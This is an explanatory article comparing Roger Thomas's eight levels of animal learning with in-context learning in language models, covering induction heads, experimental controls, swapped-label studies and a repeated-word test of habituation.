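# Which forms of animal learning does in-context learning in language models show?

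## What are the levels of learning in comparative psychology, and what is in-context learning?

Comparative psychology is the study of behaviour and mental ability across species. Much of it concerns learning, since almost every animal changes its behaviour with experience. Psychologists disagree over whether species differ in the kinds of learning they can do or only in how easily they do each kind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change with experience. Training uses a very large body of text to set a model's internal numbers. Those numbers then stay fixed, but a few examples at the start of a document or conversation still change what the model writes next, which researchers call in-context learning.

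### Thomas's eight levels

One list of the levels of learning comes from Roger Thomas, a psychologist at the University of Georgia. In *Evolution of Intelligence* (1980), Thomas set out to build an index of intelligence that would work for any species, so that researchers could compare it with measures of brain evolution. The index is based on a ranking of eight kinds, or levels, of learning. Thomas restated the ranking several times over the next four decades with little change to the levels. The briefest version is in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987).

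| Level | What the learner acquires | Animal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Habituation and sensitisation | A weaker response to a repeated stimulus (in sensitisation, a stronger one) | Single-celled organisms respond less and less to the same stimulus |
| 2. Classical conditioning | A response to a signal | Pavlov's dogs salivate at a sound that comes before food |
| 3. Operant conditioning | An action that brings a reward | A rat presses a lever for food |
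| 4. Chaining | Several level 3 units in a fixed series | Rats run a maze with 18 choice points |
| 5. Concurrent discrimination | Several level 3 units side by side | A horse keeps 20 pairs of shapes apart |
| 6. Absolute and relative class concepts | A category that extends to new members | Pigeons pick out trees they have not seen before |
| 7. Conjunctive, disjunctive and conditional concepts | Rules that join class concepts by "and", "or" or "if … then" | Squirrel monkeys choose a matching pair whenever they see a triangle |
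| 8. Biconditional concepts | Rules of the form "if and only if" | None; only humans have shown it |

Even the lowest levels of learning have conditions. A weakening response counts as habituation only if tired muscles or a dulled sense organ cannot explain it. Levels 2 and 3, classical and operant conditioning, are easy to confuse because both end with an animal doing something at the right moment. Bailey, McDaniel and Thomas (2007), in *Approaches to the study of higher cognitive functions related to creativity*, distinguish them by who controls the reward. The experimenter controls it in classical conditioning, where food follows the sound whatever the dog does, while in operant conditioning the rat controls it, because no food comes until it presses a lever.

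Chaining and concurrent discrimination both build on level 3. In chaining, an animal learns choices one after another, such as the turns in a maze. In concurrent discrimination, it learns several choices together, such as triangle against square, diamond against cross, and circle against pentagon, with the pairs presented in random order. The zoologist Bernhard Rensch counted how many pairs various animals could learn. *Investigating cognitive abilities in animals* (Thomas, 1996) lists his results: four for a perch, six for a trout, eight for a rat, and 20 each for a horse and an elephant.

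An animal can reach level 5 by rote, but level 6 requires a concept. To credit an animal with a concept, Thomas requires it to respond correctly the first time it meets a new example, because after a single rewarded trial it may just remember that object. Some class concepts, such as "tree", are absolute, meaning that each member has the defining features in itself. Others, such as oddity, are relative. A triangle is the odd one out beside two circles, and a circle is the odd one out beside two triangles. Thomas and a colleague gave rats 300 oddity problems with scented ping-pong balls, with five trials per problem. The rats beat chance on the second trial of a new problem but never on the first, so they had learned to use the outcome of one trial on the next but had not learned to choose the odd ball.

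This standard is so strict that it disqualifies much published work. Thomas rejected most claims that pigeons and rats grasp oddity, whereas Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) argued in *Concept Learning in Animals* that animals show several of the major types of concept that others had attributed only to humans.

Levels 7 and 8 combine class concepts using the operations of formal logic. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" when at least one is. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The biconditional, "A if and only if B", is true when A and B are both true or both false. In Thomas and Burdyn's squirrel monkey experiment, a triangle was the cue to choose a pair of identical objects, and a heptagon was the cue to choose a pair of different ones. The triangles and heptagons came from pools of 120 each, and every trial used new pairs of objects.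 Thomas first interpreted the monkeys' success as conditional reasoning ("if triangle, then same"). He later realised that a monkey following the rule "triangle and same go together" would make the same choices. The result is therefore evidence of level 7, but it doesn't show which of that level's operations the monkeys used.

There is no animal result for level 8. In 1980, Thomas outlined a task in which "same" goes with straight-edged figures and "different" with curved ones, and the animal must be able to apply the rule in either direction. Thomas (2016), in *Intelligence, Evolution of*, still knew of no conclusive test suitable for animals.

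### Where the ranking came from

Thomas drew on two psychologists who studied human learning, Robert Gagné and Lyle Bourne. Gagné had listed eight types of learning, each generally a prerequisite for the next: signal learning, stimulus-response learning, chaining, verbal association, discrimination learning, concept learning, rule learning and problem solving. Thomas (2019) recounts in *Learning to Learn* that signal learning, stimulus-response learning, chaining and discrimination learning became levels 2 to 5. Thomas added habituation as level 1 and left out verbal association, because Gagné treated it as parallel to chaining and hardly any animal could attempt it. Gagné illustrated concepts, rules and problem solving with human tasks, most of which could not be given to animals, so Thomas used logical operations instead, following Bourne, who had built concept tasks from truth tables.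 Gagné (1985) later classified learning by its outcome, into five varieties of capability.

An animal's score is the highest level it reaches. The score ignores the number of trials and errors, because these also depend on eyesight, dexterity and appetite. For example, psychologists once compared species by how quickly they formed learning sets. An animal forms a learning set when practice on many problems of the same kind makes it faster at each new one. Chimpanzees were right on the second trial of a new problem 90 to 100% of the time after about 200 problems, while rats managed about 55% after 1,000. But the objects differed in colour, shape and size, and rats see poorly. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) reports that rats performed about as well as the chimpanzees when experimenters used smells instead. Thomas does add a decimal for quantity within a level,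 so an animal that can chain 12 units scores 4.12. But an animal that can chain 100 units still ranks below any animal that can learn two discriminations at once.

Thomas doubted parts of the order from the start. He thought that classical conditioning may not be a prerequisite for operant conditioning, in which case levels 2 and 3 are parallel, and that the same may be true of levels 4 and 5. He also called the position of habituation tentative. Level 8 is above level 7 because logicians define the biconditional using the conditional. Bourne's counts of the trials people need suggested that the operations within level 7 also differ in difficulty.

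He was more confident that the list is complete, and held that every measure of learning, past or future, involves one or more of the eight kinds. Avoidance learning, in which an animal heeds a warning and escapes something unpleasant, combines levels 2 and 3, and maze tasks are chaining. Other forms are harder to place. In 1996 Thomas thought that learning sets might belong at level 7 or level 5; Bailey and colleagues chose level 5 and renamed it multiple discrimination learning to include them. The list has no entry for imitation or for latent learning, which Blodgett described in 1929 and Tolman took up in 1948. *Latent learning* (2025) explains that rats exploring a maze seemed to pick up information that was irrelevant to their current goal but might be useful later. One can always call such cases a mixture of the eight kinds, but this weakens the claim that the list is complete, because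 it is hard to see what result could count against it.

### How a prompt changes what a model does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The result depends on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that training has set, and on the prompt, the text that the model has in front of it at that moment. Take a prompt of made-up words, each with a colour as its label:

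> glorp red tavvin blue sneb green tavvin

The natural continuation is "blue". Training text contains no link between "tavvin" and a colour, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer blue to red. If the earlier label were "red", the best continuation would change too. This is in-context learning, in which earlier material in the prompt changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay fixed. In-weights learning is the lasting change that training makes to the weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that researchers often define each by contrast with the other.

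Attention connects the two occurrences of "tavvin". Most current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers, each containing several attention heads. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and all earlier ones, then combines information from them in the same proportions. The head's weights determine which tokens get a large share. These may be the previous token in one head and tokens related in meaning in another.

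*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a pattern. Suppose that each made-up word is a single token. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "blue" also records that "tavvin" came before it. At the final "tavvin", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, gives most of its attention to positions that record a preceding "tavvin". Here that is the position of "blue", so the head raises the probability of "blue" as the next token. The induction head's rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any A and B, so it works on words the model has never seen. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same rule favours "sat on the mat".

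The mechanism needs two layers because "blue" and the final "tavvin" share no information at first, and one layer has to supply it before another can use it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied the process in a model with only two layers and one head per layer. The model had to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs, much as in the colour example.

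How much of in-context learning induction heads explain depends on how it is measured. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th, since prediction gets easier as context accumulates. They analysed 34 transformers, and in those with more than one layer this gap widened suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models shrank the gap, but the evidence for large models was correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. In 12 models of up to 7 billion weights, accuracy depended mainly on different heads, which carry a "function vector", a compact code for the task. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector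 heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three further models. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to tasks with worked examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the prediction of later tokens. The two kinds of head are not entirely separate, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the induction circuit in larger models is also more complex than the two-layer version. Induction heads are the best-understood part of in-context learning, but they do not account for all of it.

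Comparing language models with animals requires a broad definition of in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes any sequence in which context helps, meaning that the best predictor with access to the whole history outperforms the best predictor with only the current item and its position. Learning from worked examples is then one case, alongside following instructions, continuing a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to. A definition limited to worked examples would exclude habituation, Thomas's lowest level, which involves a single repeated stimulus with no labels or task.

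### Training and prompt

The idea of learning with fixed weights predates the term "in-context learning". *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to work in the early 1990s and mentions a network from 2001 that learned to fit a curve to examples in its input. The idea gained wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises the account that came with GPT-3, which describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the model's weights over a broad range of tasks, and in the inner loop, the model adapts to the examples in its input without changing its weights.

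Small experiments can test the loops separately. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that learned to predict pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 64 rare tokens and 16 common ones. In one test, every token was rare, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. In the other, every token was common and the prompt didn't contain the relevant pair, so the answer could come only from the weights.

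The question about animal learning concerns the inner loop, in which a model's behaviour changes within a prompt. Engineers choose the rule by which training changes the weights, and they choose it because it reduces prediction error. They wrote no rule for how behaviour should change within a prompt, so it is a discovery about the model if its response to a repeated stimulus fades there or its choices come to follow reward. A prompt can also take the form of an animal experiment, with a series of trials and outcomes followed by one more trial as the test.

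Some researchers doubt that in-context learning should be called "learning". De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, accepts that it meets the mathematical definition, but found in a large set of tests that models rely on prior knowledge and on regularities in the prompt, and generalise to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. The fact that the model's weights stay fixed is a weaker objection than it seems. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that running a transformer block with a prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without the prompt after a small change to some of its weights. The stored weights stay the same, and the equivalent change lasts only as long as the prompt does.

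Training still shapes every answer. It produced the ability to learn in context, because a model predicts text across a huge range of documents better if it can use the beginning of a document to anticipate the rest. It also supplied much of what the model appears to learn from a prompt. In an example from Lampinen and colleagues, a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends on "goodbye". A model that continues with "au revoir" is showing task recognition, because it learned French in training and used the two examples to identify the task. Task learning means acquiring from the prompt a mapping that training did not supply, as with "tavvin" and "blue". Accuracy alone may not distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues cite cases in which models still performed accurately when the examples had random answers, probably because the examples only had to indicate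 which familiar task to perform.

Thomas faced the same problem with rote memory in animals, and he addressed it by counting only the first response to a new example. An experimenter can usually be sure which objects a laboratory rat has encountered. But a language model has been trained on a large part of everything people have written, very likely including descriptions of the classic animal experiments, so a stimulus has to be new to the training text as well as to the prompt.

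## What controls show that a model has learned something from its prompt?

A model cannot have memorized a stimulus that is new to it, but it may still improve within a prompt for reasons other than learning. Researchers use controls to tell these reasons apart. Controls are comparison conditions that remove one possible cause of a result and leave the rest unchanged. Animal psychologists developed many of their controls after mistakenly crediting animals with abilities they lacked or overlooking abilities they had.

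### Over-attribution and under-attribution

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to subtle cues to the right answer that his owner gave unconsciously. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares Hans with neural networks that recognise objects in images. These networks were sometimes more accurate than people, but their accuracy fell sharply when the images were changed in ways people could not see. They had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. A prompt can also contain an unintended cue, such as when the right answer always matches the label of the last example.

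Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, is the rule that when several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, researchers should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" faculties. It is meant to keep them from crediting animals with abilities they lack. In practice this usually means preferring associative learning, such as conditioning, to reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes several objections, including that it is often unclear which faculties are lower and that different kinds of simplicity can support different explanations. Morgan himself based the canon not on simplicity but on the argument that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature.

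That argument does not carry over to language models, which did not evolve. Conditioning is the modest explanation of a rat's behaviour because a rat cannot have read about conditioning. For a language model, repeating what a textbook says about conditioning may be easier than forming an association from the prompt. "Signature testing", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, does not depend on a ranking of faculties. Researchers who use it examine errors, limits and biases as well as successes, because two mechanisms can produce the same right answers but different mistakes.

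The standard example of under-attribution concerns object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, who tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues describe a parallel in language models, which made mistakes in sums with long numbers. A model receives a common number such as "100" as a single token but may receive a longer number split into awkward pieces. Accuracy rose greatly when researchers reduced this problem.

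### Rival explanations and their controls

A model that gets better at a task as examples accumulate in its prompt may be learning. It may also be recognising a familiar task, copying answers from the prompt, recalling a famous experiment from its training text, or responding to the format or order of the examples.

An experimenter can test for task recognition by randomising, swapping or inventing the labels on the examples. If the model improved only because it recognised the task, wrong labels should make little difference. The same method works with rewards, where the experimenter switches which choice is rewarded.

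Copying can look like learning whenever the right answer is also a frequent label in the prompt. Balancing the labels helps rule this out, because copying then does no better than chance. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion weights eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Preferring "cat" may not be a mistake, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat". Another condition is harder to explain as learning a rule, because Liu assigned five nonsense words to the examples at random. Four models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. They had picked up which words could be answers, but no rule for choosing among them.

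Given a prompt about a dog, a bell and food, a model might predict salivation simply because it has read about Pavlov. One control is to keep the structure of the experiment but change everything recognisable, for example by replacing the bell with a green lamp and the food with a delivery of machine parts. A stricter control uses random sequences of tokens, which models are unlikely to have memorised. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found that models could follow patterns in such sequences, but did less well when the tokens were rare. Strange symbols can therefore hide an ability, much as the container did in the dog experiment, so a failure with them is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if it also fails with common words.

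To rule out an effect of format, the experimenter needs a matched prompt that keeps the same stimuli, outcomes and layout but removes the contingency. A contingency is the dependence of an outcome on a stimulus, as when food comes only after a bell. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) does this with substitution ciphers. In one condition, each chosen token always has the same substitute, so a model could work out the code. In the other, the token gets a random substitute every time, so there is no code to work out. The difference in accuracy between the conditions measures learning. Tests of cue blocking also need a matched prompt, without the earlier trials in which one cue came to predict the outcome.

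Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, matched their prompts even more closely. Their models sorted sentences into two classes with labels such as "foo" and "bar", and each prompt was paired with another that differed in only one place. In prompts with six examples, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the odds of the right answer to the test sentence about 18-fold on average. Replacing it with a sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8%. The models were therefore using the class of the sentence that came with each label, and its exact wording hardly mattered.

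The order of examples matters because models can favour the label they saw most recently. Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads that counteract this tendency, and removing them left the model biased towards the latest label. Presenting the same examples in several shuffled orders averages out such effects. Shuffling suits only tasks in which order carries no information, so it would not work for reversal learning, where the rewarded and unrewarded options swap partway through.

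### A worked example with swapped labels

The following prompt contains film reviews with their usual labels swapped:

> A joy from start to finish: negative
>
> The plot made no sense: positive
>
> The jokes fell flat: positive
>
> I laughed the whole way through: negative
>
> Two hours I will never get back:

Task recognition predicts the answer "negative", because the reviews and the two labels are enough to identify sentiment classification, a task familiar from training, and the last review is a complaint. Task learning predicts "positive", the word that the examples pair with complaints. Other labels lead to other predictions for the same review:

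| Labels in the examples | Task recognition predicts | Task learning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "negative" | "negative" |
| Random | "negative" | No consistent answer |
| Swapped | "negative" | "positive" |
| Invented ("foo" for praise, "bar" for complaints) | "foo" or "bar" equally | "bar" |

When the examples in a sentiment prompt are labelled correctly, a model can answer accurately either by learning the task from the prompt or by relying on its training, so high accuracy is not evidence that it learned the task from the prompt. Swapping the labels separates these explanations, but it also requires the model to go against the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". The model may also have learned to say the opposite from examples in its training text. Invented labels such as "bar" avoid both problems. A model that reliably gives the right invented label must have learned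 from the prompt which label goes with which sentiment. This shows only that it learned the pairing, because it could already distinguish praise from complaint.

The score on a swapped prompt is the share of answers that follow the examples. A model that only recognizes the task would score near 0%, and one that learns completely from the examples would score near 100%. A score of 50% could mean that the model is guessing or that recognition and learning influence its answers equally.

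### What the label experiments found

Early results seemed to favour recognition. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models used the examples mainly for their format. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) offered a theoretical explanation in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proving that if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can do those tasks after seeing a limited number of examples, and that the examples do more to identify the task than to teach it.

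Random labels are a weak test of learning because they give the model no alternative rule to learn. Wei and colleagues (2023) provided one by swapping the labels. Small models largely kept using the labels' usual meanings, while large ones could follow the swap. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that sufficiently large models could also learn from labels unrelated to the task. Instruction tuning, further training to follow instructions, increased models' reliance on the usual meanings more than it improved their ability to learn new pairings.

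*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested swapped labels in eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified more than 90% of film reviews correctly, so it would have agreed with the swapped labels less than 10% of the time. After eight swapped examples, it agreed with them about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing but still a large change in its behaviour.

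The design also makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is. Krishna Kumar's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. These labels always differ, so the rate is zero whatever the model does. The prompts also kept the instruction to classify each review's sentiment, so a model that ignored the swap was following that instruction.

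Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They included transformers, state-space models (which compress earlier text into a running summary), and hybrids of the two. Contrary to what Min and colleagues found, accuracy in tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection varied strongly with the share of correct labels. When most of the labels were wrong, extra examples lowered accuracy. When the labels were consistently swapped, every model scored higher with examples than without, and models with attention gained the most. But a model without examples gives the usual answers, which this test marks as wrong, so its score starts so low that switching to guessing would raise it.

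Training that changes a model's weights can succeed where a prompt fails. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. The model did badly with only examples in the prompt and much better after further training.

Gao and Gao offer an explanation for the middling scores. In three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, they compared prompts that differed only in whether the word labels were ordinary or swapped. This allowed them to split each model's preference for the answer that fits the examples into two parts, one due to the examples and one due to the meanings of the words:

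- Ordinary labels: preference = examples + word meaning
- Swapped labels: preference = examples − word meaning

In log-odds, the examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 and word meaning contributed 2.2 to 2.7. The two contributions added up to about 5 with ordinary labels and nearly cancelled with swapped ones. A model can therefore score near chance even when it has learned a good deal from the examples. The same models did learn invented labels, which have no prior meaning to counteract the examples. Krishna Kumar, Wang and colleagues, and Gao and Gao all tested models of at most 12 billion weights, so none tested the finding that large models can follow swapped labels.

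Recognition and learning also depend on partly different attention heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored heads by what they contributed to the answer. They define recognition more narrowly than usual, as identifying the set of possible labels, and learning as matching a text to the right label in that set. When they removed the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they removed the top 3% of learning heads instead, most answers were still possible labels, but accuracy dropped by about 30%.

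Two changes to the prompts tested the division between recognition heads and learning heads. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no mapping to learn, and removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. Replacing the usual labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1" made the recognition heads much less important, while the learning heads still mattered. The result with arbitrary labels is better evidence of task learning, because with ordinary labels a head that matches a complaint to "negative" may be applying a mapping from training. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, overlapped mostly with the recognition heads.

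### De Wynter's test of generalisation

Label experiments show whether a model picks up a pairing. De Wynter asked whether a model can pick up a rule and apply it to new cases. In learning theory, a learner has learned a task if its error on new cases is very likely to be small:

> Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, both less than one half. The definition doesn't specify how the learner stores what it has learned, so in-context learning can meet it, with the model's weights fixed and the examples in its prompt. Only experiments can show whether a particular model keeps its error low enough. De Wynter's version of the definition is more demanding than the textbook version because the new cases may come from a different distribution than the examples, while the textbook version draws both from the same one.

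De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Most of the tasks came from the theory of formal languages, in which fixed rules determine whether a string of symbols belongs to a set. In one task the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of zeros. In other tasks it had to decide whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. Prompts held up to 100 examples and used little natural language, so the models had to rely on the examples. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of cases at random, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%, and a higher score would point to memorisation.

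Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100. The best average score across the four models was 94% for spotting a fixed pattern in a string, but only 63% for escaping a maze, where guessing gives about 50%. For reversed strings it was 61%, excluding at least one model because of token-limit failures. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples but made little difference when there were many. Shuffling the examples had only a small effect. These controls suggest that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on the wording of the instructions or the order of the examples.

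The scoring method makes some results hard to interpret. In another yes-or-no maze task, the models averaged 9% with two examples and no instructions, far below guessing, because answers in the wrong format scored zero. They averaged 77% with 100 examples, but part of that improvement may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o also did as well or better when every example had the negative label. Because a model that always answered "no" would be right half the time on these balanced tests, separate scores for the two labels would be needed to show whether GPT-4o had learned a rule.

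Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out steps before answering. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning. But the shifts in distribution also changed the difficulty. In the reversal task, the average test string grew from 86 to 567 characters, and a model that had learned the right rule could still make more mistakes on longer strings. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through steps by default, and expected them to do better but still have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar cases.

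### A checklist

A claim that a model has learned something from its prompt is stronger the more of these checks it passes:

- **New material:** The training text is unlikely to contain the stimuli or the pairing, and any famous experiment is in disguise.
- **Changed labels or rewards:** The model's answers follow the prompt when the experimenter swaps the outcomes or uses invented labels.
- **No contingency:** The improvement disappears in a matched prompt where the outcome no longer depends on the stimulus.
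- **No credit for copying:** The possible answers are equally common, and the experimenter scores each one separately.
- **Shuffled order:** The result survives a new order, unless order is part of the task.
- **A fair test:** The model can read the stimuli and answer in the required format.
- **New cases:** The model applies the rule to cases unlike the examples, with length and difficulty held constant.

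## Do language models habituate to repeated input?

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It involves no labels, so researchers can't use swapped or invented labels as controls. Psychologists instead look at what happens after the response has weakened.

### Habituation, sensitisation and priming

Suppose a loud tone startles a rat, and the startle shrinks over 30 repetitions. If the rat has habituated, the startle returns after a period of silence, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Tired muscles would also recover during the silence, so psychologists use two further tests to distinguish habituation from fatigue. The first tests stimulus specificity with a tone of a different pitch, which should still startle a habituated rat, whereas tired muscles would respond weakly to any tone. The second tests dishabituation by presenting a different stimulus,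 such as a flash of light, and then the original tone, which should startle the rat more than it did just before the flash.

These features belong to a list of ten that Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009. In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) treat only the decline and the recovery as necessary, because some habituating systems lack the other features.

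*Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes a test for fatigue. Fruit flies smelled an odour repeatedly until they stopped jumping at it. The experimenters then shook some of the flies for 75 seconds and presented the odour again. If the odour had come at intervals of a minute or more, the shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only rested, so fatigue could not explain the decline. At shorter intervals the two groups were similar, suggesting that fatigue contributed. Different tests for fatigue can also give conflicting results. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses to a repeated tone weakened and a tone of another frequency produced a stronger response, but the response to the original tone showed no significant dishabituation.

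According to EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization*, sensitisation, the opposite of habituation, affects the whole organism, increases early in training and later fades by itself. A response can therefore grow before it declines.

Priming has two nearly opposite meanings. In research on language, including studies of language models, a word primes itself when seeing it once makes it easier to recognise or more likely to come next. In Allan Wagner's theory of habituation, a stimulus that is already active in short-term memory provokes a weaker response. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, simulated Wagner's theory with a stimulus made up of many elements. A brief presentation activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements enter a refractory state, and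 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. Only inactive elements can respond, so a second presentation 32 moments later produces a peak about half as high as the first.

### The repeated-word experiment

The closest test of habituation in language models dates from August 2026. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave 13 open models of up to 14 billion weights a common noun repeated up to 30 times, and measured the probability of that noun at one of two places. With three copies of "river", the prompts would be:

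> river river river
>
> river river river. The word I keep thinking about is

In the first prompt, the model predicts the word right after the copies. Wang tested three models this way, and the noun's probability climbed and then levelled off at about 20 copies, as priming would predict. In the second prompt, the model predicts a word one clause later. There the probability usually rose and then fell as the number of copies grew. Wang measured the fall for each noun from its own peak and averaged the results, which ranged from 14 to 73% across the 13 models. Four of them show the spread:

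| Model | Copies at the peak of the average curve | Average probability at the peak | Average probability at 30 copies | Average fall per noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3 | 22.3% | 6.5% | 73% |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 66.8% | 37.2% | 52% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10 | 5.8% | 4.2% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 30 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14% |

The fall per noun can never be negative, because Wang picks the peak from a set of values that includes the one at 30 copies. Random variation alone would produce a positive fall, so SmolLM2 1.7B can show a fall of 14% although its average curve never turns down. Wang's main result, a positive fall in every model and with all five sentence openings, is therefore weaker than it looks.

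The average curves are a stricter test. With the opening shown above, they began to fall before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Across all five openings, however, the average was still highest at 30 copies in at least 15 of the 65 combinations of model and opening, so the fall is common but depends on the model and the sentence. It also appeared in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, where 30 of 42 average curves fell.

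### What caused the fall

Wang tested four of the models to find out which part of the prompt mattered, removing or replacing one part at a time (ablation). In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the noun's probability was 6.2% after 30 copies of it and 12.1% after three. It was 1.2% after 30 nouns with related meanings, and below 0.1% after 30 random nouns, 30 copies of "table" or no block. The related nouns made the noun's synonyms much more likely but raised the noun's own probability only a little.

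Exact repetition therefore makes the noun likely. Most of these ablations are weaker evidence about why it becomes less likely again, since the probability of a noun that is absent from the prompt can hardly fall. In an experiment that tests the fall more directly, Wang stated the noun once as an answer and then added a block of up to 30 words. When the block consisted of random nouns or copies of "table", the noun's probability did not rise and then fall, so the length of the prompt alone does not explain the effect. When the block consisted of copies of the noun, the average fall was only 6 to 14% in three models and close to zero in the fourth.

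The sentence openings might also have favored a new word. Wang checked this with openings that call for the repeated noun, such as "The word repeated above is". The noun's average probability still peaked before 30 copies in all four models.

As the number of copies rose from three to 30, the share of attention that Qwen2.5 1.5B gave to each copy in its last layer fell from 5.4 to 1.6%, but the share for the whole block rose from 11 to 47%. Two other models that predict the next word showed the same pattern. The three models thus gave the block more attention as the noun became less likely. In ModernBERT-large, which fills in a hidden word, the block's share changed little. Wang did not alter the attention, so these measurements cannot show what made the noun less likely.

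One possible cause is copy suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found it in a small model, GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. A later attention head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which raises the probability of "war". If suppression grew faster than copying as copies accumulated, it would produce a rise and then a fall, but Wang's experiment did not test for copy suppression. Copying and suppression can develop separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that early in training, before suppression had developed, Pythia models wrongly preferred a repeated name.

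A different mechanism disrupts much longer runs. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models stop repeating a word correctly after hundreds or thousands of copies. The first layer confuses a long run of identical tokens with the first token of a text, which normally receives a very large share of attention. Editing the activity of a single neuron could prevent this failure, even though it looks like tiredness.

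### Which criteria the result meets

**The decline criterion is partly met.** The initial rise is no objection, because sensitisation can also strengthen a response before it weakens. It is less clear what should count as the response. A startle is a reaction to the tone itself, whereas Wang measured how likely a model was to produce the noun later. The response could instead be the model's surprisal at each new copy, which falls as the next copy becomes more probable. But induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, could produce that fall without any habituation.

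**Recovery: not tested.** Wang never put a gap between the copies and the test sentence.

**Stimulus specificity** has not been tested directly. The closest test used prompts that stated one noun and then repeated "table". Repeating "table" did not produce the same rise and fall for the other noun, which is consistent with specificity. But a proper test would compare the response to a repeated noun with the response to a new one after the same block of repetitions.

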